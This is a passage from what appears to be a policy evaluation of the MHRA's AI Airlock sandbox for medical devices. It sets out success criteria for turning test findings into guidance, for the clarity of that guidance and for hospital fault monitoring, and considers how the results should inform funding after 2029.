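| Do findings become rules? | Final guidance or law on at least six of the eight subjects that needed clarifying after the first two rounds, with a note of which Airlock evidence it used |
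| Does this happen quickly enough? | For at least half of phase three's tests, draft guidance within 12 months of the end of testing |
| Is the guidance clear? | Approved Bodies independently give the same answer on at least 16 of 20 invented product updates, and on more than they did before the guidance |
| Are the results reliable? | An independent repeat of every product test on which guidance relies |
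| Do the monitoring methods work? | Ordinary hospitals detect at least 80% of deliberately introduced faults within a month |
| Do hospitals keep using them? | At least half of the hospitals that tested a method still use it six months later |
| Do participants gain an advantage? | Published approval times and funding for participants and for shortlisted applicants that missed out |

The MHRA would need to start on the third test soon, because it can measure an improvement only if the Approved Bodies judge the invented updates before they start following the new guidance.

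The comparison of companies will include too few to detect a small advantage, but it could reveal a large one. None of the tests measures patients' health directly, because too many other things affect it. The monitoring test comes closest, since a fault that a hospital finds within a month should harm fewer patients than one it finds after a year.

The first three tests matter most in deciding what to do after 2029. If phase three fails them, the Department of Health and Social Care would have good reason to spend the next £1.2 million a year on people who write and check the rules instead of on more sandbox testing, even if participants were satisfied.
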